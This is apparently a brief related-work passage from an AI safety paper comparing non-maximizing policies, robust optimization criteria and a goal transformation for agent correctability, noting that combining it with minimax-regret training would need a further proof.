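Other proposals cover different parts of the problem. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces maximizing with meeting several targets on average. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions robust optimization criteria as a way to train agents with limited certainty. Hudson's transformation deals with correction and applies to nearly any goal, so one could try to combine it with training for minimax regret. But the transformation changes the agent's goal,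 so a further proof would be needed that the limit on regret still holds for the original goal.
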